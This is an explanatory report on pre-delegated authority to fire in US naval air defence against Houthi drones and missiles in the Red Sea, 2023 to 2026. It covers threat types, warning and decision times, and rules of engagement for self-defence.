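# Pre-delegated naval air defence in the Red Sea campaign, 2023 to 2025

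## The campaign, the warships and the people who decide to fire

Pre-delegated authority in naval air defence is permission to fire that commanders grant before an attack, so that a ship's crew can fire without asking a superior during it. US and allied warships had this authority in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden from October 2023, when the Houthis began launching drones and missiles across those waters. The Houthis are an Iran-backed Yemeni movement that seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and now controls the most populous parts of the country. Crews had minutes at best, and often only seconds, to respond to their weapons. Under this arrangement, US ships defended themselves and nearby merchant vessels for about a year and a half, but the cruiser USS Gettysburg also shot down a US F/A-18 fighter by mistake in December 2024.

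### From the first attacks to the ceasefire, and after

The fighting at sea grew out of the war in Gaza. On 19 October 2023, twelve days after Hamas attacked Israel, the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles over ten hours. Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat* describes the ship as the target. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict in Yemen and the Red Sea* (2026) reports that US officials said at the time that the weapons were flying toward Israel, which fits better with the use of land-attack missiles.

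The Houthis formally declared on 31 October that they had entered the war. On 19 November they seized a merchant ship, the Galaxy Leader, and then attacked others with drones, missiles and speedboats. They said at first that they would attack only ships linked to Israel, but their targets were tied to dozens of nations, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*.

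Warships came under fire mostly because they were protecting merchant ships. In February 2024 Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that the overwhelming majority of recent attacks had targeted merchant ships and only a small share had targeted the US Navy (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Attacks on the two could be hard to tell apart. On 13 December 2023 the destroyer USS Mason was answering a mayday from the Ardmore Encounter, a tanker under Houthi attack, according to CENTCOM (2023), the US military's Middle East command. *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time* (Correll, 2023) reported the same day that Mason had shot down, in self-defence, a drone heading towards it, although officials were not sure that the Houthis were aiming at the destroyer.

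US and British forces began bombing Houthi sites in Yemen on 11 January 2024. A much heavier US campaign, Operation Rough Rider, began on 15 March 2025 and lasted 52 days, until a ceasefire in May. According to Fabey's *CENTCOM official notes US naval freedom of navigation in Red Sea*, Cooper testified in June 2025 that both sides were keeping to the ceasefire.

The truce bound the US and the Houthis but did little to protect merchant crews. In early July 2025 the Houthis resumed attacks on cargo ships, and early industry reports said that two Greek bulk carriers had been sunk and at least three seafarers killed (Lin, 2025, *Red Sea transits in renewed focus following Houthis' first attacks in 2025*). The attacks stopped again that autumn, when a peace plan for Gaza took effect. The next attack that the conflict monitor ACLED recorded came on 22 July 2026, when the Houthis hit a Saudi-owned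 tanker two days after announcing a blockade of Saudi shipping (Ali, 2026, *Why did the Houthis break their maritime silence to target Saudi oil?*). In late November 2026 the Houthis were threatening Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports, including Jeddah, according to *Houthis Threaten Saudi Red Sea Ports As Coalition Mounts 'Military Response'* (Abouhassira and Tolba, 2026).

US destroyers have seen combat since the Red Sea campaign. Bahtic (2026) reported in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* that USS Spruance shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on a 2026 deployment that included the war with Iran.

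### Several missions in the same water

News reports often treated operations with different commanders and purposes as a single operation. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, then commander of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, distinguished between them in a talk that appears in CSIS's *Preserving the Free Flow of Commerce in the Red Sea and Beyond* (2024).

Operation Prosperity Guardian, which the United States announced in December 2023, was a presence and information-sharing mission involving more than 20 nations. It was meant to reassure shipping companies and tell them where the danger was. An Italian officer led it through a multinational task force at the time of Wikoff's talk. A US destroyer squadron took over on 1 February 2025, according to Combined Maritime Forces' *Destroyer Squadron 50 Assumes Operation Prosperity Guardian Mission* (2025). US warships provided close escort to merchant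 ships under a separate, purely American authority, Operation Sentinel, which dated from a 2019 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. The European Union's own mission, Aspides, ran parallel to the US-led one and had much the same protective aim.

The bombing of Yemen was a separate effort, and Wikoff insisted that it had "nothing to do with" Prosperity Guardian. He began to call the strikes offensive, then corrected himself to "active self-defense strikes", which suggests that the label mattered.

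Carney shot down drones and twice struck targets in Yemen on the same deployment. A strike on a launcher ashore can wait for planning and approval from above. Pre-delegated authority concerns missiles already in the air, because the response to them cannot wait.

### What the crews had to shoot at

The ships faced four kinds of airborne threat, which appeared roughly in order of increasing difficulty. Captain Marvin Scott, who led the air wing on the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower, told Janes in June 2024 that the Houthis had started with simple surveillance drones and one-way attack drones, moved on to missiles, and were by then trying to combine them.

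A surveillance drone does no damage itself, but it was often a crew's earliest warning of an attack. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the Eisenhower's strike group (the carrier, its aircraft and its escorting warships), said in the same 60 Minutes report that his ships would detect a drone and then face a missile five or ten minutes later. His staff concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to refine their aim.

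The other three can hit a ship. A one-way attack drone carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. An anti-ship cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies low over the water. An anti-ship ballistic missile is a rocket that climbs high and comes down fast, and according to Cooper, nobody had used one against shipping before the Houthis did. In the table below, the speeds and the cruise missile's heights come from Cranny-Evans, in *Houthi maritime strike capabilities*, and the last column is calculated from the speeds.

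| Threat | Typical weapon | Top speed | Height | Time to cover ten nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone | Samad-3 | 250 km/h | Varies; may be lower than a jet | About 4½ minutes |
| Anti-ship cruise missile | C-802, the Chinese design behind Iran's Noor | About 300 m/s | 20–30 m, then 5–7 m on the final approach | About 1 minute |
| Anti-ship ballistic missile | Khalij Fars type | About 1,030 m/s in the final phase | Falls from high altitude | About 18 seconds |

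The Noor is a reasonable proxy for the cruise missiles. In January 2024 US forces seized missile parts on their way to Yemen, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Seized At Sea* (2024) matched them to the Noor family. The figure for ballistic missiles may be low, since Cooper put their speed in flight at about Mach 5.

How much warning a crew gets depends on a weapon's flight path as well as its speed. The curve of the earth hides a cruise missile flying at 20 metres from a ship's radar for much of its flight, so a crew may first see it when it is already close. A ballistic missile is faster but climbs into view, and Mason's captain, Commander Justin Smith, said he could see one coming one to two minutes out. Drones leave the most time but are the hardest to identify, and some of the airplanes they could be mistaken for were American. A serving officer complained in *Red Sea Attacks Are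 Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) that "all these drones just act like airplanes."

### Inside the combat information centre

The decision to fire is made in the combat information centre, the room where a warship's crew tracks contacts and controls the ship's weapons. Between 10 and 20 sailors are on watch there at a time, working at screens in dim light. A retired cruiser captain told Ziezulewicz that a visitor would find it calm. Everyone wears a headset, typically with a different voice circuit in each ear.

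The work runs from detecting to identifying to shooting. On US cruisers and destroyers, the Aegis combat system connects the radar, computers and weapons. It keeps a running record, called a track, of each detected object's position, speed and assigned identity, and sailors manage these tracks. *Division Officer Training*, an older Navy training text, puts an air tracker and an identification operator under a tracking supervisor, who reports to the officer coordinating the ship's weapons. Titles vary between ships, but someone has to do each job. Enlisted specialists fill many of the positions. They include fire controlmen, who, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Fire Controlman (FC)* (2023), operate the missile and gun systems and recommend how to use them. While the air warfare team deals with an inbound missile, others in the room sort electronic signals,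 follow surface ships, listen for submarines and talk to the bridge about which way to turn.

The tactical action officer leads the watch, directs the ship in combat and may fire within the limits of the captain's orders. In a story on the military news service DVIDS, one officer described the training for the post as a six-week course on ship self-defence followed by qualification in two junior watch positions. The post is held at a middling rank. In December 2025, for example, a lieutenant commander, one rank below the commanders who captained Carney and Mason, was standing the watch in the destroyer USS Mitscher (DVIDS, *USS Mitscher (DDG 57) officer stands TAO watch in ship CIC*, 2025).

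The captain, or commanding officer, answers for every weapon the ship fires but has no fixed position in this arrangement. A Navy photograph from 19 October 2023 shows Carney's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, watching over the centre during the fight. Smith, on Mason, described the seconds before a shot as the captain's to use. Robertson, however, told reporters after coming home that he had to have "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers because ballistic missiles came so fast (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). The two accounts are probably compatible, since a captain who is in the room can make the decision, but attacks came at any hour for months and no captain can be there for all of them.

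A good deal therefore depends on the watch team, which the Navy does not always keep together. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that it was "a miracle" if the same people stayed from basic training through deployment.

A cruiser's centre is busier than a destroyer's because the cruiser usually serves as air defence headquarters for the whole strike group. Its crew receives information from the carrier and the aircraft as well as its own consoles, and someone checks planes in and out by voice. The crew must also agree with the other ships' crews on what each track is.

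### Which weapon at which range

Carrier fighters can intercept threats at the greatest distance from the ships. On 26 December 2023, F/A-18s from the Eisenhower helped the destroyer USS Laboon shoot down twelve attack drones, three ballistic missiles and two cruise missiles over ten hours.

Of the ship's own weapons, crews relied most on the SM-2, one of the Standard family of missiles. Wikoff said that crews were also using the longer-ranged SM-6 and the SM-3, a specialised interceptor for ballistic missiles. By February 2024 the Navy had fired about 100 Standard surface-to-air missiles, which cost up to $4 million each, according to CBS News. A destroyer of Carney's class carries at most about 90 anti-aircraft missiles. Robertson's crew therefore learned to use the five-inch gun, a weapon for closer air contacts, against some targets once they found them predictable enough.

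The last defence is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that can search, track and fire by itself, at 4,500 rounds a minute. The destroyer USS Gravely used it on 30 January 2024 against a missile that had come within a nautical mile (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). A missile flying at the C-802's speed covers that distance in about six seconds, so the crew has very little time to discuss whether to fire.

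### Authority given to people and authority given to machines

A commander can delegate the decision to fire to a person or to a machine. A fleet commander who lets a captain shoot without asking has delegated to a person, as has a captain who lets the tactical action officer shoot while the captain sleeps. In both cases, an officer still judges each contact before firing. That officer can doubt what the screen shows, ask the operator at the next console, or hold fire even when the rules permit the shot.

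A captain who puts a weapon in automatic mode delegates the firing decision to a machine, which then fires at whatever meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. People still exercise judgement when they choose the criteria and switch the mode on, but they cannot know at that point which object will meet the criteria.

When the tactical action officer holds the authority to fire, hesitation endangers the ship because no missile is launched. In automatic mode, the gun fires unless someone stops it, so the same hesitation endangers friendly aircraft.

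In real engagements, a person still had to act before the missile launched, but the distinction between a human decision and an automated one was somewhat less clear. An officer who orders a shot relies on a track built by a computer and an identity that someone else may have entered. With ten seconds left, the officer may do little more than accept what is on the display. Robertson listed his officers, watch teams and detection systems together as things he had to trust completely.

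The captain remains responsible whether a lieutenant commander orders a missile launch or the Phalanx fires on its own. Under *The Commanding Officer*, a chapter of US Navy Regulations, delegating authority does not relieve a captain of responsibility for the safety of the whole command.

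## How much time a crew has to decide

A captain facing a ballistic missile has about 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. Smith, on USS Mason, and Cooper both put the time at 9 to 15 seconds in the same broadcast, according to the Rev transcript. Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* quotes Robertson, on USS Carney, as saying that "from start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds".

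But Smith could see such a missile one to two minutes out. The captain's decision therefore takes up less than half of the warning time. Checks before the shot take some of that time, and the flight of the ship's own missile takes much of the rest.

### From detection to launch

Reaction time is the time between detecting a threat and launching a missile at it. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 paper from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Ousborne named long reaction times, short detection ranges and slow interceptors as the main weaknesses of ships facing fast, low-flying missiles.

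Equipment that detects enemy radar signals can warn a ship of an attack before its own radar does. *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, a US Navy training text, describes an imaginary attack in which this equipment sounds the first alarm, giving a direction but no distance. A faint return on the long-range search radar supplies the distance. Some minutes later a second radar adds the height, and the crew can then work out a course and speed. The tactical action officer notifies the captain, informs the air warfare commander and then releases the weapon without asking either for permission. The target is an aircraft that has not yet fired, so the officer has time to think. A crew under ballistic missile attack has to do much the same work in seconds.

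Robertson said the first question after a detection on Carney was whether the missile was inbound. Often it was not, and on some days, he told Nieberg, the Houthis launched something that never reached the Red Sea. But two ballistic missiles fired towards Mason in November 2023 came within ten nautical miles of the ship, Scripps News reported. At the speed Cooper gave, a missile covers that distance in about 14 seconds. A crew that waits to see where a missile will come down can judge the threat better but has less time to respond. The Christian Science Monitor reported from the destroyer USS Laboon that sailors sometimes had seconds to confirm a launch, confer with other ships and open fire.

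Robertson's second question was whether the missile was "in the envelope", the region of sky that the ship's interceptors can reach. Software handles most of this check, using the target's course and speed to predict where an interceptor would meet it.

Then somebody has to make sure nobody is out on deck. The interceptors leave through hatches in the deck, and on Laboon repeated launches had burned away the paint around them. According to Logtool, Mason's crew learned to clear the decks early in case they needed to fire, and wrote the change into their procedures. Clearing the decks therefore no longer took up part of the final seconds.

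Much of the preparation for this kind of fight consists of making decisions in advance. Robertson spoke of "pre-planned responses". Thirty years earlier, Ousborne had argued that operators should use preset rules to fit the weapon system to the threat, because they could not hope to react in real time. With pre-delegated authority, a crew also has permission to fire before it needs it, just as Mason's crew had the decks ready beforehand.

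The last steps are to choose a weapon and fire it. A crew has few options against a ballistic missile but more against a drone, and choosing among them can take time. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, said that ships threw the "kitchen sink" at early attacks and later made more use of guns, electronic warfare and cheaper interceptors (Defense News' *How one warship thwarting a Houthi attack a year ago changed* (2024)). A gun has a shorter range than a missile, so a crew that prefers the gun must let the drone come closer.

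Robertson's range of 9 to 20 seconds seems to cover all these checks, while Smith spoke only of his own decision. They were answering different questions from different reporters, so the difference between 15 and 20 seconds probably means little.

### What distance and speed allow

The time before a weapon arrives is its distance divided by its speed:

time = distance / speed

The three cases below use illustrative inputs because the real detection ranges are secret. In each, the weapon flies straight at the ship at a constant speed.

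At Cooper's figure of about 3,000 miles an hour (1.34 km/s), a ballistic missile detected by radar 80 km away arrives in 60 seconds, and one detected at 160 km arrives in just under two minutes. These distances were chosen to match Smith's one to two minutes, so they give an idea of how far away his crew was seeing the missiles but cannot confirm what he said. At the lower speed Cranny-Evans gives for the Khalij Fars, the same distances would allow 78 and 155 seconds.

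For a missile that skims the sea, the limit is the curve of the earth. The greatest distance at which a radar can see a low target depends on the height of both:

d = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

Here d is in kilometres and the heights are in metres. OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator* uses this form, and *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, from a US Navy engineering handbook, gives the equivalent in feet and nautical miles. Each square root, multiplied by 4.12, is the distance from the antenna or the target to the point where the line between them grazes the sea. The multiplier would be 3.57 if radar waves travelled in straight lines, but the atmosphere bends them slightly downwards, so engineers treat the earth's radius as a third larger than it is.

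If a ship's radar is 15 metres above the water and a missile flies at 5 metres, the missile crosses the radar horizon at a distance of 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 km. At 280 m/s, it covers that distance in about 90 seconds.

Doubling the height of the ship's radar to 30 metres extends its horizon to about 32 km and gives the crew only 24 more seconds. A radar in an aircraft at 6,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from more than 300 km away, if an aircraft is in the air and passing its data to the ship.

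In the third case, the crew detects a drone 30 km away flying at 50 m/s, which would take ten minutes to arrive. The horizon hardly matters, because at that distance the same radar has a clear line of sight to anything above about 12 metres. A Samad at its top speed would still need seven minutes.

### What the interceptor uses up

The time available for deciding is shorter than any of these times, because the ship's missile also needs time to reach the threat. The intercept should happen well clear of the ship. Ousborne warned that debris from a very close intercept could damage the vessel that fired.

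The training text gives the interceptor's speed as "Mach 2+". At a cautious average of Mach 2, or about 680 m/s, the interceptor takes a little over seven seconds to fly 5 km, and in that time the sea-skimming missile comes 2 km closer. If the captain wants the missile destroyed at least 5 km away, the crew must therefore fire by the time it is 7 km away, which is 65 seconds after it came over the horizon.

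That allows one shot. If the crew wants to see whether the first interceptor worked, and still have time for another, it has to start sooner. Allowing five seconds to look at the result, the first launch must come when the missile is 12 km away, or 47 seconds after detection. The same method gives these limits for the other cases:

| Threat and distance at detection | Time to impact | Latest launch, one shot | Latest first launch, if there is to be time for a second |
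|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, 80 km | 60 s | 49 s | 12 s |
| Ballistic missile, 160 km | 119 s | 108 s | 72 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, 25 km | 90 s | 65 s | 47 s |
| Drone, 30 km | 10 min | 8.2 min | 8 min |

Every step from detection onwards has to fit within the times in the last two columns. Leaving time for a second shot takes almost nothing from the time available against a drone, but it takes more than half a minute against a ballistic missile, because the missile is flying about twice as fast as the interceptor.

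The 12 seconds in the first row fall inside the range that both captains gave. The match is partly luck, because the Navy does not publish the real values, and an interceptor averaging Mach 3 would change the figure to 28 seconds. Still, the calculation shows how a minute's warning can shrink to about 12 seconds even if no one on the ship is slow. A crew can regain some of that time by firing two interceptors together, but this uses an extra missile from a limited supply.

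Weather can change these times. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* describes data from 20 US live-fire exercises in which conditions changed the range at which the Aegis radar began tracking a target by a factor of three to four. Some layers of air carry radar waves along the surface, which lets the radar detect a low missile tens of miles beyond the normal horizon. Others leave gaps where the radar detects nothing. If bad conditions halved the 25 km range in the sea-skimming case, the missile would arrive in 45 seconds. The crew would have about 20 seconds to fire a single shot, or about two seconds if it wanted time for a second.

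After the Houthis fired on US ships in the Red Sea in 2016, the US Navy's centre for surface warfare tactics said perhaps the most significant lesson was how the environment there affected combat systems. The Navy changed its radar settings as a result. Defense News reported that by October 2024 the fleet had tuned its radars again for the new campaign.

### Which threats leave time to ask

The time needed to get an answer from a superior depends on who the superior is. An officer already following the fight on the same voice circuit might answer in half a minute. A headquarters ashore would first have to learn what the ship was looking at, so an answer in three minutes seems optimistic. Both figures are assumptions, but the conclusions do not depend much on them.

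A ballistic missile would land before headquarters had finished considering the request, even if the crew had seen it 160 km away. At that distance, the crew would have ample time for the half-minute call. At 80 km, it would have time for the call only if the ship gave up its second shot, and would then have 19 seconds left for everything else. A crew cannot know beforehand how much warning it will get, so a rule requiring the call would fail when the warning was shortest.

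The sea-skimming missile also arrives before the headquarters can reply. A quick exchange with a nearby commander is just possible if the radar performs as the formula predicts, but it would use most of the 47 seconds. Real missiles got much closer than 25 km before being stopped, including one that approached USS Gravely in January 2024.

A single drone gives a crew eight minutes, which is enough to call a nearby commander, wait, and call again, and probably enough to reach a headquarters. A German frigate had time to check with its allies before firing at an unidentified drone in February 2024. An officer on Gravely said that crews had minutes and sometimes just seconds to react (Clennett, 2024, *What it's like aboard a US warship on the front lines*). The type of weapon may explain much of that range.

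Speed alone therefore justifies delegating the decision for both kinds of missile, but not for a lone drone seen at a good distance. The crew doesn't have the drone's full eight minutes to decide, because it needs part of that time to identify the contact. A small drone may also go unnoticed until it is much nearer than 30 km, and at 5 km it is 100 seconds away. If the drone is there for surveillance, a missile could follow within minutes, while the crew might still be on the circuit discussing the drone. The stronger argument for letting the ship decide about drones is that they seldom came alone.

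### Ten hours on 19 October 2023

Carney had entered the Middle East command's waters only the day before the ship's first fight. The attack began at around four in the afternoon, so a ten-hour engagement would have ended at about two in the morning. Justin Parker, a radar technician, was in the sleeping quarters when he heard the order to "clear the weatherdecks", which he had never heard before, and wondered what it meant. According to the U.S. Navy's account, he then heard missiles leaving the ship and the five-inch gun firing. No live-fire drill was scheduled, so he realised that something was wrong.

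Two days later, Slayton (2023) reported in *Navy destroyer shot down missiles, drones over nine hours* that the fight had been longer and more complex than the Navy first admitted. The final count was 19 targets.

Robertson's upper figure for a decision on a ballistic missile, which is much faster than a drone, is 20 seconds. At that rate, 19 decisions take a little over six minutes. Even if the crew took several times as long over each drone, they spent most of the ten hours watching and waiting. On average, a new target needed a decision every half hour, though the targets are unlikely to have come at regular intervals. The team had to be ready throughout to go through the whole sequence immediately. Ten hours is also longer than a normal watch, so either the same people stayed at their consoles or others took over during the battle.

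Each shot also left the ship with fewer missiles and a more tired crew for the next one. After a run of real attacks, a crew naturally expects the next contact to be another, which saves time if the crew is right.

The four cruise missiles posed a slightly different timing problem because they were heading for Israel, as a U.S. Navy release confirms. Asking whether a missile is inbound is the wrong test when it is passing the ship. The crew has to decide before the missile flies beyond the interceptors' reach, and hesitation puts somebody else in danger.

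Robertson said most of his crew's anxiety came after this first engagement, when they did not yet know what pattern the attacks would follow. They went on to fight 51 engagements in about six months, roughly two a week. Task & Purpose noted that Carney shot down 14 drones on 16 December.

A captain has far less time to ask a superior for permission to fire on each drone in a raid of that size than on a drone approaching alone. If 14 drones approached together and each request took three minutes, the last answer would come after 42 minutes, although the drones would arrive in ten. The captain would have time for a single request to shoot down the whole group. But a superior who agreed would be authorising the ship to fire at contacts that nobody had yet examined individually, which is pre-delegated authority granted a few minutes before the shooting instead of a few months.

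## Who may fire, and who can stop a shot

A US captain in the Red Sea held two kinds of permission to fire. One came with command of the ship, and no admiral could take it away. The other came from the president or the secretary of defence, who could widen or withdraw it. Both count as pre-delegated authority because a crew that had them did not have to ask during an attack, but they differed in whom the captain could protect.

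### The right that comes with command

The basic text is the Standing Rules of Engagement, an instruction that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005 for US forces operating abroad. The Department of Defense (2023) released a heavily redacted copy in response to a freedom of information request. The six pages that set out the basic rules on self-defence are unclassified.

Under these rules, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The right extends to other US forces in the vicinity, so a destroyer may shoot down a missile heading for the carrier.

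A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection. Force that directly obstructs a US mission also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. A missile flying towards a destroyer is a hostile act. A drone that stops circling and turns towards the ship has not yet attacked, so a captain who fires at it is relying on hostile intent.

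In these rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. US forces judge whether a threat is imminent from all the facts known to them at the time, and people at any level may make that judgement. The unclassified pages give no distance or speed at which a contact becomes a threat.

Necessity is also easier to satisfy than the word suggests, because it exists once somebody commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. It lasts for as long as they continue. The captain should give a warning first if there is time, but a warning won't stop a missile. Proportionality limits the nature, duration and scope of the response to what the situation requires. Within that limit, the captain may use more force than the attacker did. Firing a $4 million missile at a cheap drone is therefore proportionate, because the test concerns force, not cost. Bombarding the port the drone came from would need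 some other justification.

Raul Pedrozo, a law professor at the US Naval War College, applied these rules to the first weeks of the campaign in the Lieber Institute's *Securing the Maritime Domain in the Red Sea* (2023). He concluded that the captains had acted lawfully each time they shot down a drone, citing the Houthis' threats, their continuing attacks on shipping, the type of drone, and its failure to answer the radio or heed warnings within ten nautical miles. Silence alone is weak evidence, since a one-way attack drone has nobody aboard to answer, but it is more useful for ruling out an airliner, whose pilots would probably respond.

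Pedrozo contrasts these cases with an Iranian drone that came within 1,500 yards of the carrier Eisenhower in the Persian Gulf and ignored several warnings. The Americans complained but did not shoot it down. That drone was much closer than ten miles and just as silent, so the decision must have depended mostly on the type of drone, who had sent it and what they had been doing lately. This is a sensible way to judge intent, but it also means that a captain whose ship has been under attack for a month may fire at a contact they would have let pass before.

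Warning zones work similarly. After an Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, US forces published a notice asking aircraft near their warships to explain themselves by radio. Entering such a zone does not make a contact a lawful target, but if it keeps coming and doesn't answer, the captain may treat that as evidence of hostile intent.

How far the right belongs to the captain is debatable. Corn's *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense* treats the use of force in military operations as a public authority and calls for the standing rules to be recalibrated. On that view, a captain who fires is acting for the state, much as a police officer does. The argument has some merit, because the secretary of defence approves the rules that contain the supposedly inherent right. In practice, calling the right "inherent" is a promise that no superior at sea will withdraw it.

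The right of self-defence is also a duty. Navy Regulations, in *The Commanding Officer*, emphasise the captain's duty to take all necessary and appropriate action in self-defence, so a captain can be at fault for holding fire. Vice Admiral Wikoff, the fleet commander, made fairly clear to his captains that he worried more about a failure to fire than a mistaken shot. He told the CSIS audience in August 2024 that he would never question a captain for firing at a ballistic missile coming down on the ship.

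### Defending somebody else's ship

Most of the ships the Houthis attacked were foreign merchant vessels, which unit self-defence does not ordinarily cover. The country where a merchant ship is registered has the principal responsibility for protecting it outside territorial seas. On 3 December 2023 a Houthi missile hit the Unity Explorer, a British-owned bulk carrier registered in the Bahamas. The Bahamas, which had no destroyers, therefore had the principal responsibility for defending it.

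The standing rules divide self-defence according to who is under attack:

| Who is under attack | Name in the rules | Whose permission the captain needs |
|---|---|---|
| The ship itself, or US forces nearby | Unit self-defence | Nobody's |
| US citizens or US merchant ships | National self-defence | Depends on an appendix that is mostly classified |
| Designated foreign forces, citizens or property | Collective self-defence | The president's or the secretary of defence's |

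U.S. Air Force doctrine likewise cautions that self-defence may or may not extend to defending others, and crews have to check their special instructions. Pedrozo adds a condition from the Navy's legal handbook that the flag state should request the help. The exception is when saving lives leaves no time to get the flag state's consent, which would nearly always be the case if a missile were about to hit a crewed ship.

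None of these sources gives the date on which Washington permitted collective self-defence in the Red Sea, but USS Carney's first engagement suggests that it did so early. On 19 October 2023 the destroyer shot down missiles bound for Israel, which Pedrozo describes as purportedly an act of collective self-defence. If it was, the crew needed permission from the highest level and must have had it within a day or so of arriving. But US officials established only afterwards that the weapons were probably not aimed at the ship, so Commander Robertson may have believed at the time that he was defending Carney, for which he needed no permission.

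In the following weeks, officials mostly justified shootdowns as unit self-defence. On 29 November, Carney shot down a drone while escorting a Navy supply ship and a US merchant vessel, and a Pentagon spokesperson said the captain had believed his own ship was under threat. On 3 December, while helping merchant ships that the Houthis had attacked, Carney shot down three more drones, all reportedly heading towards the destroyer. These accounts may be accurate, but self-defence is also the explanation that raises the fewest questions about permission, and a drone flying towards a destroyer beside a damaged merchant ship could be heading for either.

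By February 2024 the official wording was broader. According to CENTCOM's *Feb. 25 Red Sea Update* (2024), US forces shot down two attack drones over the southern Red Sea in self-defence because the drones imminently threatened both merchant shipping and nearby US warships. That wording covers merchant ships of every flag, so the wider permission was presumably in force by then. It is impossible to tell from the wording which kind of self-defence the captain was using, because a drone over a crowded shipping lane might justify all three at once.

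Wikoff also said that in 2023 the United States extended its Operation Sentinel authority from the Strait of Hormuz to the Bab al-Mandab, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. This allowed US warships to escort merchant ships that had signed up to Prosperity Guardian. Permission to escort a foreign ship presumably included permission to defend it, but Wikoff did not say what the escorts were allowed to fire at.

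Under the standing rules, a captain who is suppressing piracy can, without approval from Washington, extend unit self-defence to a foreign ship that needs help. Pedrozo considers the seizure of the Galaxy Leader piracy because he counts political violence without a state's approval as serving "private ends". It is debatable whether the Houthis, who govern most of Yemen's people, act for private ends. Even if they do, the piracy rule does not cover their missile attacks, because by Pedrozo's own definition pirates attack from a private ship or aircraft, and the Houthis launched their missiles from land.

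Security Council Resolution 2722, of 10 January 2024, did not fully settle whether a warship may defend another state's merchant ships. It took note of states' right to defend "their vessels" from attack, but the word "their" leaves it unclear whether a US destroyer may defend a Liberian tanker. Kanehara (2024), who surveyed the positions of Japan and other states, looks to the law of the sea for a theoretical basis for a "right to protect" of the kind the resolution noted. A captain cannot work out the legal question while a missile is inbound, so the ship's orders must already include permission to fire.

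### What remains classified

The public can see what a captain has to judge but very little of the guidance for doing so. The Department of Defense withheld the examples of behaviour that might show hostile intent at sea or in the air. One sentence begins "Missile capable aircraft may display hostile intent when", and the rest is missing. The public text also omits the conditions in which an area air defence commander, who directs air defence across a region, may order an engagement.

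The largest gap is in the supplemental measures, the numbered permissions and restrictions that commanders use to adapt the standing rules to a mission. The secretary of defence must approve some of them, but lower-level commanders can issue others themselves. The headings for air defence and for the protection of merchant vessels remain, but the measures under them are missing. Military lawyers help draft these measures, using guides such as the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020). A measure's number and its meaning are each unclassified, but the two together are confidential.

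These gaps limit what outsiders can conclude about a particular shot. Unless restricted, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic, so the unclassified text describes the widest freedom a captain might have had. The orders for the Red Sea may have been tighter, because commanders at every level can add restrictions. They must notify the secretary of defence when they narrow rules that the secretary has approved.

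It is also unclear whether the United States ever declared the Houthis a hostile force. Such a declaration would let US crews fire at Houthi forces without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. CENTCOM was still citing imminent threats in February 2024, which suggests that its ships were judging each contact by what it did, though a press release is weak evidence of what the orders said.

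### From the captain to the watch

The tactical action officer's permission to fire comes from the captain's battle orders, a set of written instructions on how to fight the ship.

An older slide from the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, *Battle Orders*, shows how much the Navy leaves to each captain. In its notes, the school asks future captains how much latitude they plan to give the tactical action officer to release weapons, and advises them to put the answer in their battle orders. Captains of identical destroyers could answer differently. One might let the watch fire at any inbound missile but require a call to the captain's cabin about a lone drone, while another might delegate both decisions.

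The notes also recommend engagement criteria and pre-planned responses for a ship that has to go quickly from peace to combat, as Carney had to on its second day in the region. A companion slide, *Fighting Notebook*, suggests attaching a summary of the rules of engagement, a list of who is on watch, and threat timelines. The timelines let the officer on watch look up how long a cruise missile takes to arrive instead of having to calculate it.

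A captain can delegate only the authority he or she holds, so if Washington has not authorised collective self-defence, no battle order can allow the tactical action officer to fire in defence of a Panamanian tanker. The standing rules recognise individual self-defence, but only as part of the unit's defence, and the commander may limit it. A gunner who disagrees with the captain about a drone therefore has no separate permission to shoot.

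Captains learn somewhat conflicting lessons about when to inform their superiors. The same course's *Fighting Doctrine (Notebook)* quotes Navy doctrine that surface ships should take the tactical initiative and "inform superiors of the results". According to its notes, the emphasis had shifted slightly from keeping superiors informed along the way to telling them afterwards. Reporting only afterwards lets a captain act faster, but it leaves superiors no chance to stop the shot.

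### Strikes on Yemen needed approval from higher up

The decision to destroy a missile on a launcher in Yemen followed a different route from the decision to shoot one down in flight, though both threatened the same ships. When President Biden announced the first US and British strikes, in January 2024, he said they were carried out at his direction. The United States then justified the strikes to the UN Security Council as a response to a series of armed attacks, including several on US Navy ships, in a letter quoted by GPIL, a University of Bonn project on German practice in international law.

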